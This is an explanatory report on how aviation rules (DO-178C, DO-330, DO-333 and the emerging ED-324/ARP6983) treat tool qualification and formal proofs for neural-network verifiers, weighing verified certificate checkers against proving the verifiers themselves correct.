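Civil aviation has detailed rules for using proofs as evidence. DO-178C sets objectives for airborne software and grades it from level A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods, and DO-330 covers tool qualification.

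A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. How much evidence it needs depends on its tool qualification level (TQL), from 1, the strictest, to 5. Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, gives the levels:

| Kind of tool | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces airborne code | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
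| Verifies, and also justifies skipping other work | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Only verifies | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For TQL-5, the expected evidence is a set of test cases showing that the tool meets its user's requirements. At the other levels, the tool must meet essentially the same objectives as the airborne software.

DO-333 requires the method to be sound but not the tool, and the typical evidence is peer-reviewed papers. Ishii and Fujii's Coq proof would therefore exceed the requirement, and these rules don't require a proof of a verifier's code. Cofer thinks this is right. Under the motto "Don't 'raise the bar'", he warns that stricter requirements for formal tools would discourage people from using them.

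A verified checker could still reduce the work. If it checks every answer the verifier gives, only the checker should need qualification. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues tried both approaches with the model checker Kind 2 in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. One case study produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself, and the other showed that qualifying a proof checker instead is feasible.

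A well-founded argument and a feasibility study support using a qualified certificate checker in place of a qualified verifier, but there seems to be no published case in which an authority has accepted this, for neural networks or otherwise. Authorities give credit for a tool only within a particular project that needs approval, so a feasibility study does not establish acceptance. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* observes that formal tools of any kind have rarely gone through qualification.

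A checker would probably reduce work most when the verifier is updated, because the checker can stay the same even if the verifier changes every month. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verifier, warns that every release that changes the tool's capabilities may require a new qualification.

Auditors also have to understand the evidence. According to the survey, they work with structured safety cases (arguments that connect each claim to its support) rather than raw verification results. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a verifier that lists every statement it proved, with a plain description beside each formula. A proof tree with thousands of multipliers would need a similar list.

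### The new rules for machine learning

The first joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has been delayed repeatedly. In August 2025, Jahn (2025) gave June 2026 as the target. By June 2026, ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) gave the end of the year instead. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the first version will cover only software levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

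Authorities do not yet admit neural networks at levels A and B, which weakens the case for a verified checker, at least on paper. At levels C and D, every verification tool is TQL-5, so test cases are enough to qualify the full verifier as well as a checker. If the new standard keeps these tool levels, a checker would save little qualification work until authorities admit networks at levels A and B.

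The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns from individual projects. It has approved a means of compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes, a level D function that leaves the decision to the pilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) started with general guidance and initially accepts only networks trained offline on labelled examples. Many controllers are trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error). EASA's guidance first addressed this method in a draft that was open for comment until August (EASA, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for a study of what the new standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

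Neither authority rules out formal proofs about networks. EASA and Collins Aerospace applied them to a network's robustness in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) and found that the tools needed to scale better. But Werner notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that there are still no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives.

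In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". The statement is about AI-based tools, but the same reasoning applies to network verifiers and supports the idea behind certificates.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA finds the draft standard too focused on the development process and wants more evidence about the deployed system. A proof about the final weights is such evidence if someone also shows that the aircraft runs those weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers can assess how closely the installed network matches the trained one only after integrating it into the larger system.

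### Is proving the verifier worth the effort?

There is a serious case that proving network verifiers correct is a waste of time, though nobody seems to have argued it in print. Rounding in double precision changes the lane-keeping controller's action by about 10⁻¹⁶, while few engineers know a vehicle's response to within 1%. The Rocq proof about vancomycin is exact, but it models swallowed doses instead of infusions. For the taxiing aircraft, the generator is a far greater source of doubt than a bug in the verifier. On this view, a year spent on a soundness proof would be better spent measuring the plant or testing the camera.

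Supporters of machine-checking the verifier can point to errors that researchers have found. Verifiers have certified networks with planted counterexamples, and a robustness certifier approved thousands of images as robust that attacks then broke. A plant model that is wrong by 2% shifts the next state by a limited amount, which a margin can absorb, but a wrong "safe" verdict has no such limit because the missed counterexample can be anywhere and as bad as the network allows.

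A correct proof also shows how much modelling error the system can tolerate. Let a be the plant's true factor, with a ≥ 1.2, e the largest sensor error, and w the strongest wind, at least 0.4. The vehicle stays within |x| ≤ 1 if

(a − 1.2) + 0.7e + (w − 0.4) ≤ 0.1.

A factor of 1.23 uses 0.03 of the 0.1 margin, a sensor error of 0.05 uses 0.035, and wind of 0.42 uses 0.02. The total is 0.085, which leaves 0.015 for rounding. Engineers can measure each of these quantities, but the inequality is not useful if a faulty verifier reported a margin that doesn't exist.

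The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because checking certificates with a small program that has been proved correct takes much less work than proving a large verifier correct. Checking certificates this way is probably worth doing now for controllers with a few state variables and a well-measured plant, but for a camera-based controller, a better account of the images should come first.

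Engineers can test the plant assumption while the vehicle drives. The model limits the magnitude of x' − 1.2x − u to 0.4, and an on-board computer with an accurate position sensor can calculate this value after every step. The vehicle can't leave the lane in a step unless the magnitude exceeds 0.5, so a reading of 0.45 shows that the model is wrong while the vehicle is still safe.
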